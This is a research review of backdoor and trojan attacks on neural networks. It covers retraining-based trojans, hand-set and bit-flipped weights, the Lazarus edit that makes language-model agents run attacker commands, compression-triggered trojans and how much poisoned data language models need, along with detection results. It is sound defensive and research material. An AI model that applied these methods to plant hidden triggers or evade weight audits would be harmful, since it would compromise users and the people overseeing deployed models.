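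Retraining finds these reductions because of the stand-in images. The changes can be small. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) tests trojaned models released by Liu and colleagues, using a detection method based on the average weights leading to each output. The method missed the trojan in an age recognition network, partly because the weights had changed relatively little and partly because the weights for the target output were unusually small to begin with.

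### Simpler versions that failed

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to avoid the work of computing a trigger and rebuilding a dataset. They found that using an arbitrary logo as the trigger hardly worked, because such a logo tends to have a small effect on many neurons and a large effect on none. Retraining then has to enlarge many weights to turn these small effects into the target output, and so many changes are difficult to compensate for. In a related test, they assumed the attacker had some of the training data, looked for the neurons that responded most to a given logo, and raised those neurons' weights by hand. Clean accuracy was 65% and the success rate was 64%.

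Liu and colleagues also tried incremental learning without the stand-in data. This method trains a network on new examples while trying to preserve what it already knows, without using the old data. They applied it to the face network, using public photos of other people with the trigger added. The network gave the target output for 99% of triggered public photos, but for only 36% of triggered photos from its original dataset. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points to 73.5%. They attribute the lower rate on the original photos to incremental learning's small weight changes, which are not enough to outweigh the network's strong existing response to a face it knows.

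They also tried computing a trigger that activates the target's output directly instead of through an inner neuron. Clean accuracy was 78.0% either way, but the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 18.7% on known people and from 100% to 39.7% on strangers. A small patch may have too little influence to force the output, whatever its pixels. Because the chosen neuron is now the output itself, the attacker also has no later layers to retrain. This makes the attack close to an ordinary adversarial patch, which has to exploit the network as it is.

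### Results on five networks

Liu and colleagues attacked networks for five tasks. In the table, "original data" comes from the dataset supplied with each network, and "other data" comes from similar datasets. Each time is the total for all three steps.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Clean accuracy after the attack (drop in points) | Success on original data | Success on other data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
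| Faces | 38 | 15,241,852 | 75.4% (2.6) | 95.5% | 100% | 87 hours |
| Speech | 19 | 4,995,700 | 96% (3) | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Age | 19 | 1,002,347 | 55.6% (0.2) | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Sentence attitude | 3 | 19,502 | 75.5% (3.5) | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.7 hours |
| Simulated driving | 7 | 67,297 | – | – | – | 1.7 hours |

Liu and colleagues describe these accuracies as those of the untouched networks, but their other results show that the figures belong to the trojaned networks. They report an average of 2.35% additional test error on clean data, and average success rates of 96.58% on original data and 97.15% on other data. The success rates cover only the four classifiers, because the driving network outputs a steering angle and has no such rate.

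The speech network recognises spoken numbers, and its trigger is a short noise mixed into the recording. With the noise, the network classifies a spoken "five" as "seven". A small patch makes the age network classify a woman over 60 as between 0 and 2 years old. The third network classifies sentences as positive or negative, and a trigger sequence of five words in a 64-word input makes it classify the sentence as positive.

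The driving network steers a car in a simulator, and the trigger is a billboard beside the road. Retraining made the network steer slightly right whenever the billboard is in view. Its squared steering error was 0.018 on ordinary scenes, the same as before the attack, and 0.393 with the billboard in view. The car eventually left the track because these small errors added up from frame to frame.

Almost all the time went into making the stand-in data. For the face network, computing the trigger took 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218, but model inversion took 5,000 minutes, because the attacker has to repeat the search for each of 2,622 people. These times add up to more than three and a half days, although Liu and colleagues claim in the paper that they can trojan a very complex model within a day. Their conference slides give "several days" for the face network on a laptop with no graphics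 processor, so the attack is slow, but almost anyone could run it.

An attacker who can also get a public test dataset can make the trojaned network look better than the original to a user who compares them only on that dataset. When Liu and colleagues added such data to the retraining, accuracy on it exceeded the original network's by 7.9 points for age, 1.6 for faces and 0.3 for sentences, with no change for speech. They point out that the networks had probably just overfitted to that dataset. The attack's success rate also fell, to 67.2% for known faces.

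They also adapted the trojaned age network to recognise gender, as a user might, by retraining its last two layers. The new network no longer had the original target output, but the trigger still lowered its accuracy from 76.2% to 56.0%. In a network adapted from a clean one, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 74.8%.

### Trigger size and choice of layer

A larger trigger improved both the success rate and the clean accuracy. When the trigger covered 4% of a face photo, the success rate on known people was 71.5% and clean accuracy was 55.2%, nearly 23 points below the original network's. At 7% the figures were 98.8% and 72.0%, and at 10% they were 100% and 78.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The speech network showed the same pattern. Inputs with a small trigger are harder for the network to distinguish from clean ones, so retraining probably has to distort more of its normal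 behaviour to make the trigger work.

Making the trigger more transparent lowered its success rate but barely affected clean accuracy. On photos of people the network was trained to recognise, an opaque square succeeded 98.8% of the time, a 30% transparent square 86.8%, and a 70% transparent square 36.2%. On photos of strangers, the 70% transparent square still succeeded 91.0% of the time. An attacker who wants to pass as someone else may well be someone the network wasn't trained to recognise, so the lower figures could understate the danger.

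The trigger's shape also made a difference. A watermark spread across the whole photo succeeded 59.1% of the time on known people, compared with 95.5% for the Apple logo. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small region, so a thinly spread pattern is more likely to get lost. Using every neuron in the chosen layer of the face network lowered the success rate from 86.8% to 53.4%, because many of those neurons are hard to activate.

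The best layer for the chosen neuron was usually somewhere in the middle of the network. In the early layers of an image network, each neuron receives input from only a small part of the picture, so most of the trigger has no effect on it. Choosing an early layer also takes more computation, because the attacker must retrain every layer after it. Near the output, too few layers are left to retrain. For the face network they released, Liu and colleagues used the first of the last three fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives input from the whole preceding layer.

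### The proposed defence

Liu and colleagues suggest checking which outputs a network's mistakes go to. In the untouched face network, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the 2,622 people, whereas in the trojaned one clearly more of them went to the target person. This makes sense if retraining has not fully compensated for the stronger link to the target's output, because borderline images will then tend to be classified as the target.

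The test is easy to try, but they did not measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean network as trojaned. A clean network's mistakes are not always spread evenly either. An age network, for example, is likely to confuse neighbouring age ranges. They also don't specify whether they counted mistakes only on clean images. If they also counted mistakes on triggered images, a user who does not know the trigger could not repeat the test.

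Blurring or simplifying each input, a defence against adversarial examples, worked less well. Reducing the face photos to one bit per colour channel lowered clean accuracy from 71.75% to 30.4%, but raised the attack's success rate on known people from 83.65% to 96.65%. Blurring weakened the trigger, but after some extra retraining on blurred photos, clean accuracy fell too.

### What later work kept and what it dropped

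Later attacks also computed a trigger for chosen neurons. *TBT* (2019), which changes individual bits of a network's stored weights, uses almost the same cost function with a target activation of 10.

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much computing the trigger helps. They used CIFAR-10 images and, unlike Liu and colleagues, retrained with real data. With a faint trigger of three by three pixels, a computed pattern succeeded 91.5% of the time and a fixed one 72.4%. With an opaque trigger, the rates were 99.9% and 93.3%. When they scattered the nine pixels at random over the image and kept them faint, the rates were 98.5% and 97.6%. Computing the trigger therefore helps most when the trigger is small, faint and compact.

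Pang and colleagues also measured how much the most active neurons differ between triggered and clean inputs, on a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 1 (no overlap). A network without a trojan scored 0.03, one with a computed trigger scored 0.61, and one with a fixed trigger scored 0.59. Ordinary poisoning with a fixed trigger therefore separates the neurons about as well, even though the attacker doesn't choose a neuron in advance.

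The rebuilt data turned out to be unnecessary. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, replaced it with images that need not have anything to do with the network's task. Such images have no correct label, so they used the original network's output as the label. If f is the original network and f′ the altered one, their attack minimises

average of ℓ(f′(x), f(x)) over unrelated images x + λ × average of ℓ(f′(T(x)), t) over the same kind of images with the trigger

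This is the attacker's objective from the first section, with f(x) in place of the label y. The attack also adjusts λ during retraining, depending on which of the two aims is further from being met.

One attack used photos of celebrities to trojan two networks that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photos of objects and animals. It succeeded more than 99% of the time on both, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Real ImageNet photos worked only slightly better. But when the celebrity photos were used with BadNets-style training instead of the attack's own loss, clean accuracy fell to 0.1%. Apparently, almost any images will do as long as the training holds the network's outputs steady while implanting the trigger.

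On the same face network, Lv and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 76.85% and an attack success rate of 96.86%, slightly better than Liu and colleagues' 75.4% and 95.5%. Their attack took 14 minutes, while Liu and colleagues' attack took 87 hours, partly because Lv and colleagues used a server with a fast graphics processor. They tried to run the older attack on the same server but could not match its published results, so they used its published time for the comparison.

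Lv and colleagues also found that an arbitrary trigger can work without the original data if it is large enough. On CIFAR-10, a fixed pattern of four by four pixels succeeded 52.0% of the time and a computed one 90.8%. At eight by eight pixels, about 6% of the image, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues' face trigger covered a similar share of the image, so their arbitrary logo probably failed more because of how they retrained the network than because of the logo itself. Lv and colleagues still retrained only the later layers, as in the older attack.

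*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) still uses model inversion, with the same kind of smoothing, as a fallback when the attacker cannot find data similar to the training set. Liu, the first author of the 2018 attack, adapts the search for a trigger into a defence in a doctoral thesis, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*. The method stimulates neurons inside a suspect network, measures how the outputs change, then computes a trigger to confirm that a suspicious neuron belongs to a trojan.

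## Can a trojan be written straight into the weights or the architecture?

Liu and colleagues' attack works without the original training data, but it still retrains the later layers. An attacker can also skip the retraining by setting the weights of a few neurons by hand.

Suppose a and b are the brightness of two corner pixels, from 0 to 1, and one neuron computes

max(0, 10a + 10b − 15)

When both trigger pixels are 1, the neuron outputs 5. When only one is 1, the sum is −5, and when both are 0, it is −15, so the output is 0 in either case. If the neuron feeds into the target class with a weight of 4, the trigger adds 20 to that class's score. A stop sign that scored 9 for "stop sign" and −2 for "speed limit" now scores 18 for "speed limit", so the network misreads it. Without the trigger, the neuron doesn't change any of the scores.

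This neuron fires whenever a + b exceeds 1.5, so an overexposed photo could set it off by accident. The attacker can prevent that by adding a term of −10c, which requires a third pixel c to be dark. The sum for an all-white corner is then −5. Finding a place for the neuron is harder. A real network rarely has a spare neuron wired directly from two pixels to a class, and many of its neurons do useful work.

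### Adding neurons or reusing them

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, added new neurons to a network without changing its original weights. The added neurons form a module of 32 neurons in four layers, which reads one region of four by four pixels. Each trigger is a pattern of 5 black and 11 white pixels in that region, so there are 4,368 possible triggers. They trained the module to recognise the triggers and to output zeros for everything else, including random patches of ordinary photos. They call the attack training-free because the victim's network needs no training.

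A final step mixes the module's output with the network's own:

α × module's output + (1 − α) × network's output

Here α, the weight on the module's output, is between 0.5 and 1. If α = 0.7 and the module detects its trigger with full confidence, it contributes 0.7 to the target class, while the network contributes at most 0.3 to its own top class. On a clean image the module outputs zeros, which doesn't change the network's ranking of the classes. The highest probability would then be at most 0.3, which looks odd, so Tang and colleagues rescale the result to make the confidence look normal.

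The reported attack success rate is 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task, even with a separate trigger for every class. The added module has 0.01% as many weights as VGG16, a widely used image network. But the attacker must be able to add neurons and connections, and a user who compared the network's structure with the published design would find them.

In 2022, Hong and colleagues implanted trojans in existing image classifiers by handcrafting changes to their weights, without poisoned data or retraining. Their attack success rate stayed above 96% across four datasets and four architectures. Setting the weights directly also gave them more freedom than poisoning does, which they used to evade many of the existing methods for detecting or removing trojans.

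### Flipped bits and edited associations

An attacker can also change the weights of a network that is already running. In *TBT*, Rakin and colleagues computed a trigger for a few influential neurons, then searched for stored bits that, when flipped, would connect those neurons to the target output. In the usual format for eight-bit whole numbers, flipping the first bit changes a weight of 5 to −123. On a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photos, flipping 84 of the 88 million bits sent 92% of triggered test images to the target class.

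The attacker must know the model's weights and be able to change chosen bits in the computer's memory, for example by reading nearby memory cells so often that the disturbance flips those bits. The model file on disk stays clean, so inspecting it does not reveal the trojan.

Language models offer another way in, because some of their layers work roughly like a store of associations. Let k be the list of numbers that represents a phrase, W a layer's table of weights and Wk what the layer returns for that phrase. To make the layer return v instead, an editor can use

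W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The edit doesn't change the result for inputs at right angles to k, but it partly changes the result for inputs similar to k. Researchers developed more careful versions of this edit to correct facts in language models. BadEdit, published in 2024, uses the same approach to associate a trigger with a target output. It needed only 15 examples and reached attack success rates of up to 100%.

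These edits lose exact control over the tokens as the target output gets longer, according to Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *Lazare, veni foras*. This matters when the target output is a computer command, which may fail because of a single wrong character.

### How Lazarus reuses dormant neurons

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft built an attack called Lazarus to make AI agents issue such commands. An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes text, and a surrounding program carries out any action it finds there and adds the result to the model's input. A short command can fetch and run a much larger program, so a target output of a few tokens can let the attacker do anything the agent has permission to do.

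Lazarus edits neurons in the model's last block, where they have the most direct effect on the next token. For an internal state h, each of these neurons adds

silu(g·h) × (u·h) × d

to the state from which the model computes the next token's probabilities. The function silu is a smooth relative of max(0, z) that is close to zero when z is a large negative number. The weights g and u determine when the neuron fires, like the 10s in the toy neuron. The weights d determine which tokens become more likely when it does, like the outgoing weight of 4.

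The attacker needs neurons the model can spare. Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary inputs. In two of their three models, switching off 128 neurons was guaranteed to move no more than about 2.2% of the probability between tokens, on average. One of those two models has over 12,000 neurons in its last block.

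Each reused neuron produces one token of the target output. The first fires when the trigger is present, the second when the trigger and the first token are present, and so on, so a seven-token output takes about seven neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions. To guarantee that clean behaviour hardly changes, they also require that, at each step of the target output, a flat boundary can separate the model's state from its states on clean inputs and at the other steps.

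They tested whether simple classifiers could tell triggered inputs from clean ones by the model's internal state, and the classifiers often could. This makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't establish the stricter separation the proof requires. Some of the classifiers' accuracy came from the surrounding text, since they did better than chance even on text that ended before the trigger.

With Lazarus, the attacker can calculate the new weights directly from recorded agent sessions. Using these calculated weights alone often disturbed the model's behaviour on clean inputs, so Zeng and colleagues added a few hundred training steps that change only the chosen neurons. For one trigger on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer terminal, these steps reduced the average change in clean predictions from 2.82 to 0.0022, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions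 are identical. Lazarus therefore avoids retraining the whole model, but its best results still depend on some training.

The attacker must be able to run the model to fit the edit, and to change the stored weights before deployment. They don't need control over the agent's instructions or the software around it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide the access. An employee with permission to change the weights would already have it.

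An AI agent also found the central idea. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, had asked Claude to investigate whether a model could be trojaned without retraining. Zeng and colleagues date the discovery to February 2026 and credit it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A follow-up, *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), investigates whether general-purpose language models can write such edits from plain instructions, without seeing examples or running the target model.

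### How well Lazarus worked

Zeng and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger: a phrase in the user's request, and a piece of text that turns up while the agent is working, such as in a tool's output. The target output in the main tests was a harmless command that prints a marker. These are the results for triggers that turn up during the work:

| Model | Edited neurons | Training examples | Attack success rate |
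|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

On a third model, Gemma-4-31B, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with a phrase in the request and 100% of the time with the other kind of trigger. Those figures may be too high because they come from the data used to choose the attack's settings. On Qwen, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time on the equivalent data but only 83.7% in the final test.

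Most of the tests used recorded sessions and gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, which is easier than writing the whole command unaided. When Nemotron generated its own text, the success rate was still 98.9% for triggers in the request and 98.7% for the second kind. In the recorded sessions, the target output never appeared without the trigger. With free generation, it appeared in about three of 2,169 clean sessions (0.14%) for the second kind of trigger.

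The edited models scored slightly lower on ordinary tasks. The original Qwen completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and the two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model tried each terminal task only once, so the four-task difference could be due to chance. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the original was right 61.7% of the time and the edited versions 57.5% and 60.4%.

Different agent programs expect commands in different formats, and a small edit does not transfer easily to all of them. Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons in Qwen so that it would produce one command in 15 formats. In the final test, the complete output was correct 74.8% of the time in one familiar format, 26.2% in another, and 40% in a format that was not in the training data. In most of the failures in the 26.2% format, every token of the command was correct but the punctuation around it was wrong. The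 figure of fewer than ten neurons therefore applies to a short output in a known format.

Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* and Help Net Security.

### How auditors found the edits

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that advanced AI agents can detect the threat by identifying unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited variants of three models and on 103 unedited models. They gave each model to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions of up to two hours. The agents could read the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no information about the trigger.

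GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited models and reached no decision on the rest, but it also reached no decision on 99% of the unedited models. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly classified 93.2% of the unedited models as unedited, but it identified only 56.1% of the edited models and wrongly classified 41.2% of them as unedited.

Such results need careful interpretation. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered the marker from the target output, but one of those neurons happened to appear in an example in its instructions. In a separate session with the unedited model, it mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering.

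The edits leave traces because a few neurons have to override the rest of the model. In the toy network, a neuron with weights of 10 and an outgoing weight of 4 would stand out if most weights were below 1. Zeng and colleagues based two automatic checks on how the AI auditors recognised edited models. These look for neurons whose three sets of weights are unusually large or small. They added three more checks based on how Lazarus works, such as whether a neuron's output weights point towards one particular token.

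Together, the five checks flagged 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). The test was small, and the detector was trained on other edits made by the same method. False alarms would also be a serious problem for a site that hosts many models. If 10 of 10,000 models carried a Lazarus trojan, a detector with these rates would flag about 9 of them, along with about 970 clean models.

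Comparing the model with its original weights avoids most of this guesswork. If nobody has changed the model since the edit, only the edited neurons differ. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights, but it tends to make small changes to many of them, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison, so users need to know where a model came from. The comparison fails if the supposed original already contains the trojan, which could happen if an insider edited the weights before release.

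Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. A proof by Zeng and colleagues supports this concern. They show that every edited neuron must have large weights if there is one neuron per token and the neurons' effects are strong and distinct enough. If the attacker spreads the edit over more neurons, the guaranteed minimum size of the largest neuron's weights falls. They did not test whether this would defeat their detector.

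### Trojans in the architecture

All of these attacks store the trojan in weights, so a victim can remove it by discarding the weights and retraining from scratch on clean data. This would erase the triggers even from the module that Tang and colleagues added. In 2023, Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a trojan built into the architecture can survive retraining from scratch.

Suppose the published code for a network includes a fixed step that adds

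20 × max(0, 2a + 2b − 3)

to the score of the first class, where a and b are the two corner pixels again. The step adds 20 when both pixels are 1 and nothing when only one is. Its numbers are part of the code, so training never adjusts them. On clean photos the step also outputs zero, so it causes no errors that training could correct elsewhere in the network.

The attacker cannot predict what weights the victim's training will produce, so the trojan can't depend on anything the network learns. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore build a link from the input to the output that carries the trigger's signal past the trained layers. They hide the trigger detector among operations such as pooling, which normally has no weights. The attack works only if the victim copies the architecture without noticing the extra operations. Users can find these operations by reading the code closely, or avoid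 them by building the network from a trusted implementation.

A model file can carry a similar trojan without any suspicious source code. Many formats store the model's computational graph, the list of operations that turn an input into an output, and an attacker can add operations to it. The security wiki OffSecML says this technique works on models for any kind of data and that the trojans persist through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally keeps the existing graph, so this is a weaker claim than surviving retraining from scratch.

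### Trojans that appear after compression

Users often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer possible values, so that it fits on a smaller computer. An attacker can choose weights that are harmless until someone rounds them. Take a neuron that computes

max(0, 0.6a + 0.6b − 1.4)

When both trigger pixels are 1, the sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs 0. Rounding each number to the nearest whole number gives max(0, a + b − 1), which outputs 1 for the same input and still outputs 0 when only one pixel is bright. Testing the original network would therefore not reveal the trojan, even if the tester knew the trigger.

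In 2024, Egashira and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on language models. Unlike the hand-built neuron, it requires training. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Further training within those limits makes the full-precision model behave normally, but rounding the weights to compress the model restores the bad behaviour. The compressed models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker had chosen or refused harmless requests. Compression takes the place of the trigger, so the input doesn't need to contain a special phrase.

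That attack worked on simple rounding methods. In 2025, the same group extended it in *Mind the Gap* to GGUF, a family of more complicated formats that many people use to run language models on their own computers. They report a gap of 88.7 percentage points in insecure code generation between the compressed and full-precision models. A developer who tests only the full-precision model can miss the hidden behaviour, so safety tests have to include the compressed version that users will run.

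## How much poisoned data does a language model need?

A large language model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly copied from the public web. An attacker can publish poisoned text there, but only a limited amount, so the danger depends on how the amount they need grows with the training set. One hypothesis is that the poison has to make up a fixed share of the data. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison. The other hypothesis is that the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, however much clean text surrounds them. Larger models would then be no safer, and a developer who collected more text would give the attacker more places to plant the documents.

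Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of a model's training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted trojans by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same number of tokens. Their results are therefore consistent with an attack needing either a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned tokens.

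### Pretraining with a fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the two hypotheses against each other. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. Larger models therefore saw proportionally more clean text. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run three times, which made 72 models.

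Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining. A trojan that makes a model answer harmful requests can only be measured after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

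To measure success, they had each model continue 300 pieces of text it had not seen, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. If a model assigns the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n tokens of a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens are far less probable, so gibberish has a much higher perplexity. Souly and colleagues judged that text was visibly degraded when perplexity rose by more than 50.

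With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes, but 100 were not enough. Models of different sizes also learned the trojan after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest corpus and 0.00016% of the largest. The share was 43 times smaller in the largest corpus, with no visible loss of effect. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each corpus.

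| Model size (weights) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues then tried a different target output: the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers also released copies saved during training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The starting point also made little difference, whether it was a quarter of the way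 through the original training, halfway through or almost at the end.

Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this. Poisoned documents scattered across a web corpus would be spread over separate steps anyway.

### Why clean data might not dilute the poison

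The toy traffic-sign classifier from the section on poisoned training data suggests an explanation. Only the poisoned photos changed w₂, the weight on the trigger pixel, because that pixel was dark in every clean photo. If training goes through the data once, in small batches of a fixed size, adding clean photos adds batches that don't change w₂, so the poisoned photos can still change it just as much.

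In a language model, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on clean text can disturb a trojan. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models further on clean data, the attack success rate slowly fell. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution by clean data. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

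The share of poisoned data may still be the right measure for an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the loss of quality on clean text as a function of the poisoning rate.

### Fine-tuning and instruction tuning

A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so even a few dozen examples can be a noticeable share of it. Souly and colleagues report that *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) made the model T5 treat a chosen word or phrase as negative with as few as 100 poisoned examples. But like most work on fine-tuning, the paper did not examine the effect of changing the amount of clean data.

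Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The data contained harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, an equal number without the trigger and with a refusal, and ordinary harmless requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests that contained a similar but wrong phrase, so it had learned the trigger fairly precisely.

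They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with the switch to German as the target output. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula that fits these results is

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(cᵐ)

where n is the size of the dataset, m is the number of poisoned examples and c is about 0.9. With no poisoned examples the exponent is 1 and the rate is close to zero. Each further example shrinks the exponent, so the rate approaches 100%. To keep the rate at 80% while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker has to raise m by only about 17%. That is why the title says "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one is a summary of their data and may not hold for much larger datasets.

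The number depends on the training settings, though. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, the attack needed 90 poisoned ones to pass 80% at the smallest step size tested, and 20 when the steps were 16 times as large. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout the dataset. Putting them all at the beginning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed removed the trojan.

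A more complicated behaviour can take many more poisoned examples to implant. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden tool call in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A run counted as successful if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the data.

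This supports the idea of a fixed number, but the clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, a much narrower range than Souly and colleagues covered. The clean examples also helped keep the trojan hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the model started to misbehave without the trigger.

### What 250 documents can't show

The figure of 250 documents is for one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this is a nuisance but doesn't leak data or sabotage code, and that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and whether trojans planted in pretraining would survive realistic later training.

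The largest model Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion weights, is also small by the standards of 2026. Even the open models that Zeng and colleagues edited in the Lazarus experiments had 27 and 31 billion. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same from 600 million to 13 billion weights, which is a reason to expect a similar number for somewhat larger models, but nobody has published the same experiment at the scale of the leading systems. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and Souly and colleagues never went above about 40.

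The attacker must also get the poisoned documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that a comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of being included, so an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in.

### A harder behaviour in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous target output, a command chosen by the attacker that an agent would run in a computer terminal. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, in training that included instruction tuning, preference training and practice on terminal tasks.

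Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first contained made-up conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The second stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. The prose worked much better: with the 4-billion-weight model and the more effective of two triggers, 92.7% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. They suggest that clean training overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned belief, which would explain the gap, but they did not test this directly.

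The more effective trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can turn up in a user's own request. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. These are the results for the prose documents, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size (weights) | File path: at least one success in 32 tries | File path: success per try | Rare string: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string: success per try |
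|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The success rate per try corresponds to the attack success rate elsewhere in this report. Hu and colleagues prefer the count across 32 tries because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Larger models were more vulnerable on both measures. But all three sizes trained on the same corpus with the same poison, so this comparison shows the effect of model size and does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters.

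The poisoned documents in these experiments were about 200 tokens each, so 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish, and about 240 times as many tokens. Hu and colleagues also trained five models with only 250 poisoned documents, including one with 4 billion weights, and none produced the command after the clean training. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-weight model produced it at least once for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, or in 0.07% of tries.

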